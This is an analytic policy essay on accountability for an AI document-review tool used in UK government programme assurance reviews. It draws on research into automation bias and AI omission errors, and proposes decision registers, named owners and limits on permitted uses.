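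Workers without help were right 69.3 per cent of the time. Those who saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it selected were right 73.3 per cent of the time. This evidence helped when the AI's own verdict was correct and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, but worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When the researchers later repeated the test with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

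In a programme review, a note that three pages discuss the supplier's funding would be evidence, and a finding that the funding is unconfirmed would be a verdict. Public descriptions suggest that Assure Assist produces something closer to a verdict, with a link to the evidence. Its users are also practised, although online workers are a poor substitute for accredited reviewers with decades of experience.

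Subject experts did worse than the law students in another test. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of ratings that were two points out, compared with 55 per cent of those that were four points out. They also rarely revised their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI. In an assurance review, a record of who disagreed with a finding would therefore not show whether the disagreement affected the rating.

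*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model was unsure. The most effective form of help raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. The paper treats this as a sign of over-reliance. The over-reliance is fairly mild, though, because people did not do significantly worse with a wrong model than with no model.

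Omissions are more worrying, because a reviewer has nothing to click on when a finding is missing. The best evidence comes from medicine, where many doctors now use AI to draft consultation notes and summarise patients' records. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits of AI-drafted notes in which omissions made up between 54 and 86 per cent of errors. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* covers a task closer to Assure Assist's, because the software summarised existing documents. In 147 sets of comments on the summaries, ten physicians reported missing information more often than invented information.

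An obvious remedy is to have a second language model check the first. Fox and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of notes, each a sound note and a copy with one error. Eight versions of the checker were scored on how well they told the two apart, with 0.5 being chance. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. The checkers improved when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but even the better of two such methods found only 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions.

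People may not share this blind spot. Fox and colleagues point to an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but *For the record*, a review of the same technology, concludes that omissions may be especially hard for people to notice. The review also cites evidence that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. However, a doctor checking a note has usually spoken to the patient and can compare the note with what they remember. A reviewer who used the tool instead of reading the bundle has no such memory, and would have to read the documents to find out what the tool had missed.

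Some of the more pessimistic research may also underrate professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no evidence of it in four. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the answer, while all four used experts on tasks from their own field. Accredited reviewers belong with the experts, and they care about getting the rating right.

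Even so, motivated professionals do not check everything. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use AI to draft documents, respondents verified 70 per cent of the content on average, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. The survey could not distinguish complacency from a sensible focus on the riskiest passages. Better models will not necessarily solve this. Newer ones should make fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1, which the Los Angeles tool used, but in the radiology experiment a long run of correct answers led readers to trust the incorrect ones too.

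### Who takes the blame

If checking varies this much, it matters who is blamed when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame often falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and can hide the part played by those who designed and managed it.

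One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off emergency pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects to accounts of the accident that mention only those mistakes.

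Green found the same pattern after Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the software in effect did the same, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that a policy of human oversight makes it easier to shift blame from the software to its operators, because the policy has already named the operator as the safeguard.

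A review team leader could end up in a similar position. Suppose the preferred supplier's parent company has withdrawn a financial guarantee, and the only mention of it is in an annex that Assure Assist fails to retrieve. The team follows up the tool's top findings, hears nothing alarming in interviews and rates the programme green. A year later the supplier collapses. NISTA's briefing note makes the leader accountable for the review, and the Playbook makes end-users, who here include the leader, responsible for the outputs they rely on. But someone else chose the language model, wrote the table of criteria and decided that the tool was good enough to use. The leader joined after those decisions were made and had little time to read the whole bundle.

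The comparison with Three Mile Island is limited because the operators had to act within minutes on misleading readings, whereas a review team has days, can request more papers and can question the finance director directly. If the tool had flagged the guarantee and the leader had dismissed the finding without opening the link, it would be fair to hold the leader to account. The leader has real control over findings that the tool displays but much less over those it omits, and the Playbook's duty on end-users to check that outputs are accurate does not distinguish between the two.

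People might also blame the sponsor instead of the leader. Released reports do not name the leader, and the sponsor is more of a public figure. Press coverage is central to Elish's account of how people assign blame, and the press would find the sponsor first. Blaming the sponsor would be worse than blaming the leader, since the sponsor may not have known that the reviewers were using AI.

### The case for general wording

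One advantage of general wording is that it still applies when the tools change. Scout has already changed its name and moved to another part of government, and its language model can change between reviews. A rule written around the screens and features of early 2025 would already need rewriting, but "people remain responsible for decisions" is as true of Assure Assist as it was of Scout. General wording also covers uses that nobody foresaw, such as a reviewer pasting a risk register into a chatbot.

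A general statement of human oversight also leaves room for professional judgement. Green opposes vague policies but accepts that many good policies set a standard and leave its application to context. NISTA has reason to want this flexibility too, since it has warned reviewers against treating the gate workbooks as checklists. If every AI finding needed a signature and a written reason, a team might spend its first day clearing trivial findings and have less time for interviews, where it is more likely to discover that the relationship between the sponsor and the supplier has broken down. The Los Angeles evidence suggests that a structured list can help people check facts, but checking facts is only part of a reviewer's job.

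AI is now built into ordinary office software, and the National Audit Office notes that it often runs in the background without users noticing. Requiring a named decider and an audit trail for every use would create unnecessary work, for example when software tidies up an interview timetable. For uses like that, a sentence reminding staff that they are responsible for their own work is about the right amount of governance.

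The argument from cost is the weakest of the three for Assure Assist, because it depends on the tool's use staying low-risk. The National Audit Office lists "pilots drifting into live use without proper controls" among the main pitfalls of testing AI. A phrase like "support rather than replace" can make this drift harder to see, because it fairly described an experiment on 11 projects but would sound just as reasonable if every team in government read the tool's list before the documents.

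A statement of oversight can also combine general and specific wording. Article 14 sets broad duties for every high-risk system and adds a two-person check for one especially dangerous use. A similar statement for assurance reviews would keep the general sentence for timetables and meeting notes, and add more exact wording for the few points where a tool's output could change a rating.

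## Making named people answerable for specific decisions

Before a review, its organisers could define accountability more exactly by listing the decisions that an AI tool's output might change and that would matter if they went wrong. They would give each decision to a single accountable person, who would record the evidence they used, what they chose and why, in enough detail for somebody else to check. The list is a decision register, and a choice recorded this way is an observable decision.

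A Gate 3 review of our case-management system might involve hundreds of small choices, so the register has to be a short list of decisions such as whether the tool is fit for this kind of review, which of its leading findings the team drops, and what the sponsor does about a recommendation that began as an AI finding.

Government guidance on AI already takes some steps towards this. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a model for public bodies that run AI services, gives each area of governance one accountable person and requires every live service to keep a decision log. It also has a four-point scale for scoring a team's claims about its service. A bare assertion such as "We have tested this" scores one. To score four, the team must say what the test found, what control it put in place, who owns that control and when they will revise it. NISTA's statement that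 Scout supports rather than replaces its assessors would probably score one.

### The fields of a register

The table has eight fields, each filled in twice for the same decision. Assure Assist flagged the preferred supplier's funding as unconfirmed, and the team decided not to follow this up.

| Field | What belongs in it | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | A question with more than one possible answer | AI findings on finance | Should the team pursue the finding that the supplier's funding is unconfirmed? |
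| Accountable person | One name and role | The review team | A. Morgan, review team leader |
| Answers to | Someone who can demand an explanation | Blank | The assurance lead |
| Date | When the person decided | During the review | 14 October, before the first interview |
| Evidence | The AI output, and whatever the person read or heard besides it | Tool output and documents | Finding 4 from the run of 12 October; business case, page 40; parent company's guarantee, annex F |
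| Choice | What the person decided | Considered | Drop the finding |
| Reason | Why, including the best point on the other side | Team content | Page 40 is older than the guarantee, which covers the whole contract. The parent can withdraw it at 30 days' notice |
| Later check | What someone else can look at, and when | Blank | Finance director to confirm on the first day that the guarantee still stands |

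The vague entry may be true, but a team could have written it without reading anything, just as easily as after an hour's careful reading. With the usable entry, the assurance lead can open annex F and check whether the guarantee covers the contract. The entry also protects Morgan if the parent company withdraws the guarantee a month later, because it shows that the decision was based on something true at the time.

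The "Answers to" field names the person to whom the review team leader answers, which NISTA's notes don't specify. The assurance lead is a suggested choice, and a department might prefer someone further from the review. The evidence field holds references instead of copied passages, so NISTA could keep the register after the reviewers dispose of their papers. Entries that draw on interviews would have to leave out names, since interviewees speak on the understanding that they won't be named.

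Dropped findings need recording more than pursued ones, which already leave traces in the interviews and often in the report. The register can't include problems that the tool missed, because nobody knew about them. But somebody decided which documents a person would read in full and which the team would leave to the software, and the register can include that decision.

### What a register makes possible

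Naming who made a decision lets others check it. It also makes it possible to hold each party accountable for what it controls. Alastair Williamson-Pound, technology chief at a firm that supplies government, supports this in Computer Weekly's *The government's AI push needs clear accountability*. He argues that a supplier should answer for releasing a new model whose training data makes it much more biased, and a buyer should answer for accidentally feeding sensitive data into a search tool. Morgan can drop finding 4 but cannot change the language model, so the same principle would make Morgan accountable for the finding and whoever chose the model accountable for that choice.

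Having to name someone for each decision also exposes gaps early. For example, the public accounts of Assure Assist name no tool owner, so they would not show who accepted the tool's error rate for Gate 3 reviews. Williamson-Pound thinks gaps are inevitable when decisions involve several departments and no one person is fully accountable for validating the AI. A few emails can fix a gap found early, but after the supplier has collapsed it is much harder to find anyone willing to be named.

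A little practical evidence suggests that allocating duties in detail helps people find problems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built an assessment method around a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life. Assessors interview each person about whether they did their part. The researchers tried the method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report early signs that it finds problems specific to each system. They did not test whether the people named in the matrix then made better decisions.

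### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands goes back to the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. In *The Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson, like Bovens, preferred to judge officials by their own part in a bad result rather than blame the hierarchy or the whole group. His test was whether each official had helped to cause the result and had acted freely and knowingly.

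*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) explains that whether an investigator can name a responsible person depends largely on how the failure is described. It may be impossible to name an individual who caused the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, but possible to name those who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, the question of who made the case-management system fail has no good answer, but an investigator may be able to name the person who decided that nobody needed to read the annexes. A register makes people describe decisions at this level before they know the outcome.

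Thompson also argues that executives can be at fault for a subordinate's lapse even if they did not foresee that particular one, because some lapses are so common that any competent official should take precautions against them. Overlooking a paragraph is a common error of this kind for a language model, so the model's owner could not reasonably be excused for not predicting which paragraph it would miss.

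The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Its report attributed the disaster to such things as a "failure of imagination" and information that "was not shared". Thompson objects that a reader who wanted to redesign the jobs involved could not tell which ones to change. So a record of who decided what is useful even to people who don't want anyone punished.

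Individual responsibility has limits. Thompson accepts that the harm from a great organisational failure can exceed the total that one could fairly blame on the organisation's members. Braham and van Hees distinguish two ways this difficulty arises. In a "responsibility void", several people's actions combine to produce a result for which none of them is responsible. Where responsibility is fragmented, at least some people are responsible, but for different features of the result.

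A register works well when responsibility is split among several people, because it shows who owned each part. It can't establish who is responsible for a failure when everyone acted reasonably. Suppose the tool owner tested Assure Assist on business cases, the programme team put the guarantee in an annex, and the team leader relied on the test results. Each decision was sensible. If the tool then misses the annex, the risk goes undetected even though all three entries in the register are defensible. AI probably makes such combinations more common by adding developers and model suppliers to those involved. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of AI's effect on the public sector in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*.

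Thompson proposes appointing overseers, named people who monitor how the organisation works and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, they can be held accountable, even for a failure that many hands caused. Thompson admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more, and warns that adding a line to existing job descriptions is not enough. For AI-assisted reviews, the overseer would read registers from many reviews and notice recurring faults, such as the tool missing annexes. Without an overseer, a register can show who did what in one review but will do little to prevent the same failure in the next.

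### Whether accountability makes people check

Investigators could use a register even if it didn't change anyone's behaviour at the time. The larger hope is that people will take more care over a decision if they expect to explain it. AI may weaken that care, since MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that AI input diffused users' perceived responsibility for racial bias.

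The classic experiment is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), which used a simulated flight task in which an automated aid helped people to monitor events but was sometimes wrong. In an earlier study with a similar aid, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, students missed an average of 2.4 out of six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students who had no aid. In the 2000 experiment, the researchers made some participants accountable before they started. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more, overlooked what it missed less often, and were less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

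Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern computerised aircraft fly simulated flights containing similar traps. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to check and to say they feel accountable.

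Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, both about monitoring a system for faults. In earlier accountability research, the experimenter was present as an authority figure, which is rarely true of ordinary work. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer simulation with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources and got different scores. This suggests that accountability can affect behaviour without an authority figure present, but the second group had an unusually strong reason not to make an effort. How long the effect lasts is unknown, which matters for reviewers who will use a tool dozens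 of times.

The most relevant test with a tool presented as AI had discouraging results. *Check the box!* (2023) describes an experiment in which 93 people, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard to choose five out of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard overrated two applicants for each job and underrated a third because it failed to recognise an academic title. Users could discover this only by opening the more detailed pages.

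One group received only basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. The third read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

The third group felt more responsible, giving an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 against 2.6 in the basic group, but they did not check significantly more. The people who had read about errors did check significantly more, opening an average of 15 of the most detailed assessment pages in the first task, compared with 8 in the basic group. None of the groups chose significantly better applicants. The task may have been too easy to show a difference, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Laboratory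 volunteers also tend to assume that someone is judging them, so the basic group may have felt accountable too.

Even allowing for those caveats, the result casts doubt on the idea that naming people and requiring them to explain their decisions will make them check carefully. It casts more doubt on general statements of oversight, which usually only remind people that they are responsible. A sensible response would be to put the tool's known errors at the top of the register, where reviewers will see them before they start. The International AI Safety Report (2026) concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so accountability is worth having but is unlikely to be enough by itself.

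### Judging the method or the result

Psychologists distinguish between process accountability, where a reviewer answers for how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability, where they answer for whether it turned out well. For a long time, researchers mostly preferred process accountability because they thought worrying about results makes people anxious and defensive. A register seems to fit that preference because most of its fields concern evidence and reasons.

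Later experiments on process accountability had mixed results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found in three studies that process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability in fairly simple tasks, but not in more complex ones. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2023) found that having to justify the process made no difference to how accurate people were or how they reached their judgements.

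*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found that neither kind of accountability led to better performance overall. Outcome accountability did better in the six experiments with complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better in the three with simple tasks, by nearly a full standard deviation. Results varied widely within both groups. Three experiments are also very little evidence for such a large effect, especially when one of them measured performance by how many product ideas people could think of.

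The largest of the nine is the most like real work. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for following guidelines on good forecasting, for accuracy, for both or for neither. Participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by a certain date, and revise their forecasts as events unfolded.

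Forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who were not. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time. But those who had to defend their process shared what they knew more effectively, and people who read their explanations made better forecasts as a result. Holding forecasters accountable for both led to better accuracy than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than accuracy accountability alone.

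Rating a programme is a complex judgement, so this evidence favours some accountability for results, but that is difficult in assurance reviews. Forecasters in the tournament repeatedly learned within months whether they were right, while a team leader gives one rating per review and may wait years to learn the outcome. Acting on the rating can also change the result, as with an early-warning flag. It would therefore be unfair to judge Morgan on whether the case-management system eventually works.

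Smaller outcomes can be checked sooner. The finance director can confirm within a day whether the guarantee still stands, and the new team can see by the next gate whether a concern its predecessors dropped has come back. The "later check" field is for recording these results, so that a reviewer answers for the method on the day and for a modest, checkable outcome afterwards. The tournament also suggests that written reasons will help the next review team more than they help their author.

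### A precedent from banking

British financial regulators have named individuals in this way since 2016. After the 2008 crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or saying that decisions were collective. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which applied first to banks and later to insurers and most other financial firms.

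A regulator must approve people before they take up certain senior posts. The firm supplies a statement of responsibilities for each person, setting out what they are in charge of. Banks and other large firms also keep a map of how all the responsibilities fit together. Some responsibilities must have an owner, so a gap should be visible in these documents before anything goes wrong.

When a firm breaks a rule in an area a manager is responsible for, the regulator can act against the manager personally only if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. The standard is what someone in that position could reasonably have done. Parliament's original version of this rule would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped that requirement.

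A case at the bank TSB closely parallels programme assurance. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its main supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines, so the organisation was still held accountable alongside the individual.

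Evidence on the regime's wider effects is weaker. The Prudential Regulation Authority's own evaluation in 2020 reported that most firms thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. But those firms were answering their regulator, and the regime reached all banks at once, so there was no comparison group. Cases against senior managers have been rare, perhaps because managers became more careful or because failures to take reasonable steps are hard to prove. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators began consulting on how to make the regime less burdensome.

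The regime also assigns managers areas of a business rather than single decisions. Records of decisions matter mainly because managers can use them to show that they took reasonable steps. A bank executive also has a large salary, a staff and years to put things right, while a review team leader visits for a few days. Assurance reviews could sensibly borrow the map and the reasonable-steps test, but there is little case for personal fines.

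### Objections

**Box-ticking.** Reviewers could fill in a register without thinking, and after twenty reviews they might just paste "page checked, no concern". Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns of human oversight turning into a "procedural checkpoint" that preserves accountability only in name. A longer form would make this worse. It helps to keep the entries few and have someone read some of them. For example, an assurance lead could pick two after each review and open the cited pages. *Check the box!* suggests planting errors in a system and pointing out the ones that users overlook, which would expose a pasted entry fairly quickly. If nobody has time to do either, the objection holds and the department should not bother with a register.

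**Defensive records.** People who expect an inquiry to read their reasons may write them to protect themselves. They may also make defensive decisions, such as pursuing every AI finding or settling on amber because nobody gets into trouble for caution. Chang and colleagues describe a similar incentive in process accountability, where following standard practice gives people an excuse if the results are bad. A reasonable-steps test would reduce the pressure, because a well-reasoned decision would remain defensible after a bad result. Assurance leads could also help by praising people for dropping weak findings. Some defensiveness will remain, particularly if officials think a register might be released under freedom of information law. NISTA would have to decide whether to black out names in the register, as it does in review reports.

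**Judgements that form gradually.** Reviewers often cannot say when an amber rating became red. They form their view over several days of interviews and conversations, and an entry written afterwards will make that process look tidier than it was. Giving every reviewer a separate part of the rating to defend could also make it harder for them to agree. *Do the Right Thing* argues that managers who answer to different groups may have this difficulty, because each favours their own group's way of deciding. A finance specialist and an engineer on the same review team could easily do the same.

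The register need only record the points at which the conversation commits the team to something, such as the lines of enquiry, the dropped findings and the final colour rating. The leader answers for these on the team's behalf and notes any serious disagreement. For the rating, the register would only need to list the two or three facts that would have changed it. The rating would still be a judgement, but the accounting officer could ask about those facts as well as the colour.

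Naming people in a register risks scapegoating, because a person is easier to blame than a department. In the economic model in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (2024), naming one responsible person can stop team members from free-riding, but only if nobody can punish the rest of the team. Applying this to a whole review would make its leader an example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

Naming one person per decision divides accountability among the people involved. Morgan answers for dropping finding 4, the tool owner for choosing the model and accepting its error rate, and the sponsor for acting on the report. This protects people from being blamed for each other's decisions only if the register includes those made before the review began. A register confined to the review team would be worse than none, because it would document the leader's choices in detail and leave out everyone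 who had shaped them.

**Failures that no decision caused.** Programmes also fail because staff are overworked or because nobody likes to bring the sponsor bad news. Some of these conditions can be traced to a decision. Reviewers may have lacked time, for example, because an official allowed two days for reading 150 documents. A culture of optimism is harder to trace, and it would be unjust to blame it on whoever signed the last entry. The department and its accounting officer have to answer for that sort of failure, and Thompson's overseer is best placed to spot it. If forty registers in a year show team leaders dropping findings because they ran out of time, the overseer should talk to whoever sets the length of reviews.

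## Deciding what the tool may be used for

Before a reviewer reads any AI findings, somebody has to decide what the tool is for, whether to use it in this review and whether the programme's papers may go into it. Officials can easily merge these decisions into one announcement that "we're using AI on this review", without anyone in particular having made them. The decisions belong to different people because each depends on different knowledge. The tool owner can see how the software behaves across many reviews, the assurance lead knows this review, and the sponsor knows what is in the documents. NISTA's published guidance doesn't allocate these decisions, so the table is a proposal based on the roles NISTA has defined.

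| Decision | Who makes it | What they need to know | What they may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which uses to permit at all | Tool owner | What kinds of programme and document testers have tried, where the tool failed, and the highest security marking the system can hold | Any use, gate or type of programme without good enough evidence behind it |
| Whether the tool suits this review | Assurance lead | The permitted uses, the state of the documents, and whether the team will have the time and skills to check the output | The tool as a whole, or any one permitted use of it |
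| Whether the programme's documents may go in | Sponsor | Where the documents go, who can read them, whose language model processes them, what the team will do with the results and when someone deletes the files | Any document, or all of them |

A use goes ahead only if all three agree to it, so any one of them can rule it out. For example, if the tool owner has approved Assure Assist only for proposing lines of enquiry, an assurance lead who is short of reviewers can't let it draft the report.

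The existing timetable suits this quite well. The assurance lead could raise the use of the tool at the assessment meeting, and the sponsor could answer by the planning meeting. The team leader usually joins too late to make the initial decision, but should be free not to use the tool, because the leader is accountable for the report.

If a sponsor refuses to let a document be put into the tool, the reviewers should still be able to read it themselves. Otherwise, a sponsor could escape scrutiny by citing confidentiality. The reviewers also need a list of what the sponsor withheld from the tool. In our case-management example, the parent company's guarantee is in annex F. If the sponsor had withheld that annex as commercially sensitive, Assure Assist would have flagged the supplier's funding as unconfirmed even when working correctly, and the team would need to know that the missing annex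 was the reason.

### From finding a page to suggesting a colour

"Using Assure Assist" could mean at least four things. The tool could find the pages about the supplier's finances, propose that the team investigate those finances, draft the paragraph of the report that criticises them, or suggest an amber rating for the programme. A permission that doesn't distinguish between these uses is nearly as vague as "support rather than replace". Evaluators elsewhere already separate such tasks. *Balancing innovation and rigor*, from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, introduces a guidance note that proposes different measures of a language model's performance for different tasks, including classifying, summarising and synthesising text.

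The case for limits gets stronger from one type of use to the next because fewer people are left to catch a mistake, and they have less to check it against. When the tool is used for searching, a reviewer can open any page it finds, and someone may still come across a page it misses while reading or in an interview. To keep that chance of finding missed pages, the tool owner might permit searching only if a person also reads the main documents in full.

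Proposing lines of enquiry involves more judgement, because a ranked list also implies what the team can ignore. But Government Project Delivery's published accuracy figures cover this use, and describe how well the tool mimicked human judgement. They are some evidence for permitting it, but almost none for letting the tool write findings or choose colour ratings.

Drafting findings is harder to justify. A review team reaches its findings by comparing documents with interviews, and the tool has only the documents. Giving it the interview notes would fill that gap, but few interviewees would expect their words to go into a language model. Reviewers given a fluent draft may also correct its sentences when they should be asking whether the finding is right. The tool owner could reasonably let the tool tidy the wording of a finding the team has already agreed, but exclude drafting from scratch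 until somebody has tested it.

The tool owner should not allow the tool to suggest ratings in live reviews. Reviewers decide a rating after the interviews, and they can't confirm that a programme is amber by checking a page in the bundle. The best argument for allowing suggestions is that a tool that applied the same criteria every time might expose differences between review teams.

That possibility is worth testing without affecting live decisions. The Innovation Growth Lab's *Neotec shadow experiment* tests AI-assisted assessment of real applications for innovation funding without influencing who gets the money. NISTA could do something similar by having a tool rate programmes after their review teams have reported, then comparing the results. NISTA would have to ask the sponsors first, because a sponsor who agreed to AI help with a review hasn't agreed to an experiment.

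The Early Warning System needs its own list of permitted uses. A flag might reasonably prompt a phone call or an earlier review, but it shouldn't set a project's published rating or appear in the sponsor's performance appraisal. Sponsors have no bundle to withhold, because the system runs on data that departments already send. The Government Analysis Function's *Unlocking the potential of major projects’ data, HM Treasury* describes the government's shared platform for project data, which works on a "share-once-use-again" principle and grew from 650 users to 7,000 in about 18 months. Reusing data spares departments a lot of duplicate reporting, but it also means that a figure supplied to report progress can later feed a forecast the supplier had never heard of. NISTA should tell departments about each new use. Accounting officers already approve the project data in the annual report, so they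 would be well placed to object.

### Putting the documents into the tool

NISTA's *Data and Information Security* (2026), a guide for review teams issued in August, sets out the rules for handling programme papers. The programme team marks each document with its security classification. At the assessment and planning meetings, the programme and the reviewers agree how to exchange, store and dispose of the papers. Every reviewer then has "an individual responsibility" to keep the material secure at all times.

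Most of the guide's practical advice is about laptops, post and email. Reviewers should lock a laptop in the boot of the car while driving, watch for passengers reading over their shoulder, and make sure the recipient of a fax is expecting it. The guide does not mention AI tools. NISTA says that most of its toolkit is unchanged from the version it inherited from the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which may be why the guide still covers faxes.

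Some of the older rules still help, such as the classifications, which give the tool owner a ready-made boundary. Routine correspondence and minutes are usually OFFICIAL. Detailed personnel records and commercially confidential contract terms are OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, which would include the draft contract in our example. Information that could damage defence capabilities is SECRET, and reviewers may email it only through accredited secure systems. This affects a good part of NISTA's work, because the Ministry of Defence had 44 of the 189 projects on the portfolio in March 2026. Official descriptions call Assure Assist secure but don't give the highest marking it may hold.

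In the same guide, NISTA warns that a large collection of OFFICIAL material may need encryption even if no single document in it would. Assure Assist puts the whole bundle into one searchable database, so the tool owner has to consider the sensitivity of the collection as well as the marking on each file.

The guide also supports giving the sponsor a veto. A reviewer needs the SRO's agreement before taking OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE papers out of the office to work on at home. It would be odd if uploading the same papers to a language model did not need that agreement too.

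The rule of individual responsibility doesn't transfer so well, because a reviewer can control which files they upload, but not who administers the server or whether the model's supplier keeps a copy. It would be fairer for reviewers to answer for uploading only what the sponsor agreed to, and for the tool owner to answer for what happens inside the system. NISTA may revoke the accreditation of any reviewer who still holds data after the review, including anything they generated themselves, and nobody should lose their accreditation over a copy that only an administrator can delete.

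The procedure for lost data has a similar gap, because it leaves out the tool owner. The reviewer tells the sponsor, the programme team and the review team leader, and the leader makes sure that the department's assurance coordinator and NISTA (or the equivalent body) know. The tool owner should also be told, because they would be best able to stop a second leak if the data leaked through Assure Assist.

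Commercial and personal information need some care even when the markings permit an upload. A sponsor can agree on behalf of the programme but can't waive a supplier's contractual right to confidentiality, and the sponsor's agreement doesn't replace a data protection impact assessment. The Public Sector Fraud Authority tells users of its Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator not to upload personal information, and the software also replaces names, addresses and phone numbers with asterisks. Assure Assist couldn't copy this approach unchanged, because some of its checks are about people, such as whether the sponsor has an appointment letter, and would be difficult to carry out with names masked. Replacing names with job titles might work better.

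### What a public record contains

*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the official guidance on the government's transparency standard for algorithmic tools, explains how to fill in a record. Each record begins with a short description for the general public. More detailed sections cover the tool's owner, its purpose, how people use its output, the models and data it relies on, and its risks.

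The ownership section names the organisation, the team and the tool's senior responsible owner. That owner should ideally be accountable for how people use the tool in practice, "not just for the technical delivery", which suggests that Assure Assist's owner should be at NISTA rather than i.AI. The decision-making section covers what information the tool gives people, what they decide or review, what training they need and how anyone can appeal. In the guidance's fictional example of a tool for allocating school places, a director approves the final allocation and the council counts how often staff override the tool.

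There appears to be no published record for Assure Assist, under either of its names, or for the Early Warning System. In June 2026 the list of organisations in the government's collection of *Algorithmic transparency records* included the Treasury and the Cabinet Office but not NISTA. This is weak evidence, because the list also omitted the Public Sector Fraud Authority, which has published a record. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* provides better evidence. It reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. Scout was in beta testing that spring, so probably nobody had identified it as in scope.

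The tool probably doesn't need a record. The duty is narrower than the AI Playbook's summary suggests. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a tool that doesn't deal directly with the public needs a record only if it significantly influences a decision-making process "with public effect". This includes pilots and tools that only assist a decision. A gate review can have economic effects on organisations, such as a supplier waiting for a signature, but it gives advice about a programme, and the policy is aimed at specific operational decisions about individuals, organisations or groups. The Early Warning System seems even less likely to be in scope, because the policy's examples of exempt tools include forecasts that aid risk assessment for things like the energy grid.

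NISTA could publish records anyway, as the policy allows. Other departments have done so for tools that the public never sees. Computer Weekly mentions a record for an internal HR tool at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Treasury itself has published one for a system that sorts its correspondence. Most teams need only three to five hours to write a record once they have gathered the information. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced a revised template better suited to language models. If NISTA couldn't fill in the ownership section, it would learn that the tool's ownership was unclear.

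The fraud authority's record makes a good model, because its tool resembles Assure Assist and its users are also specialists inside government.

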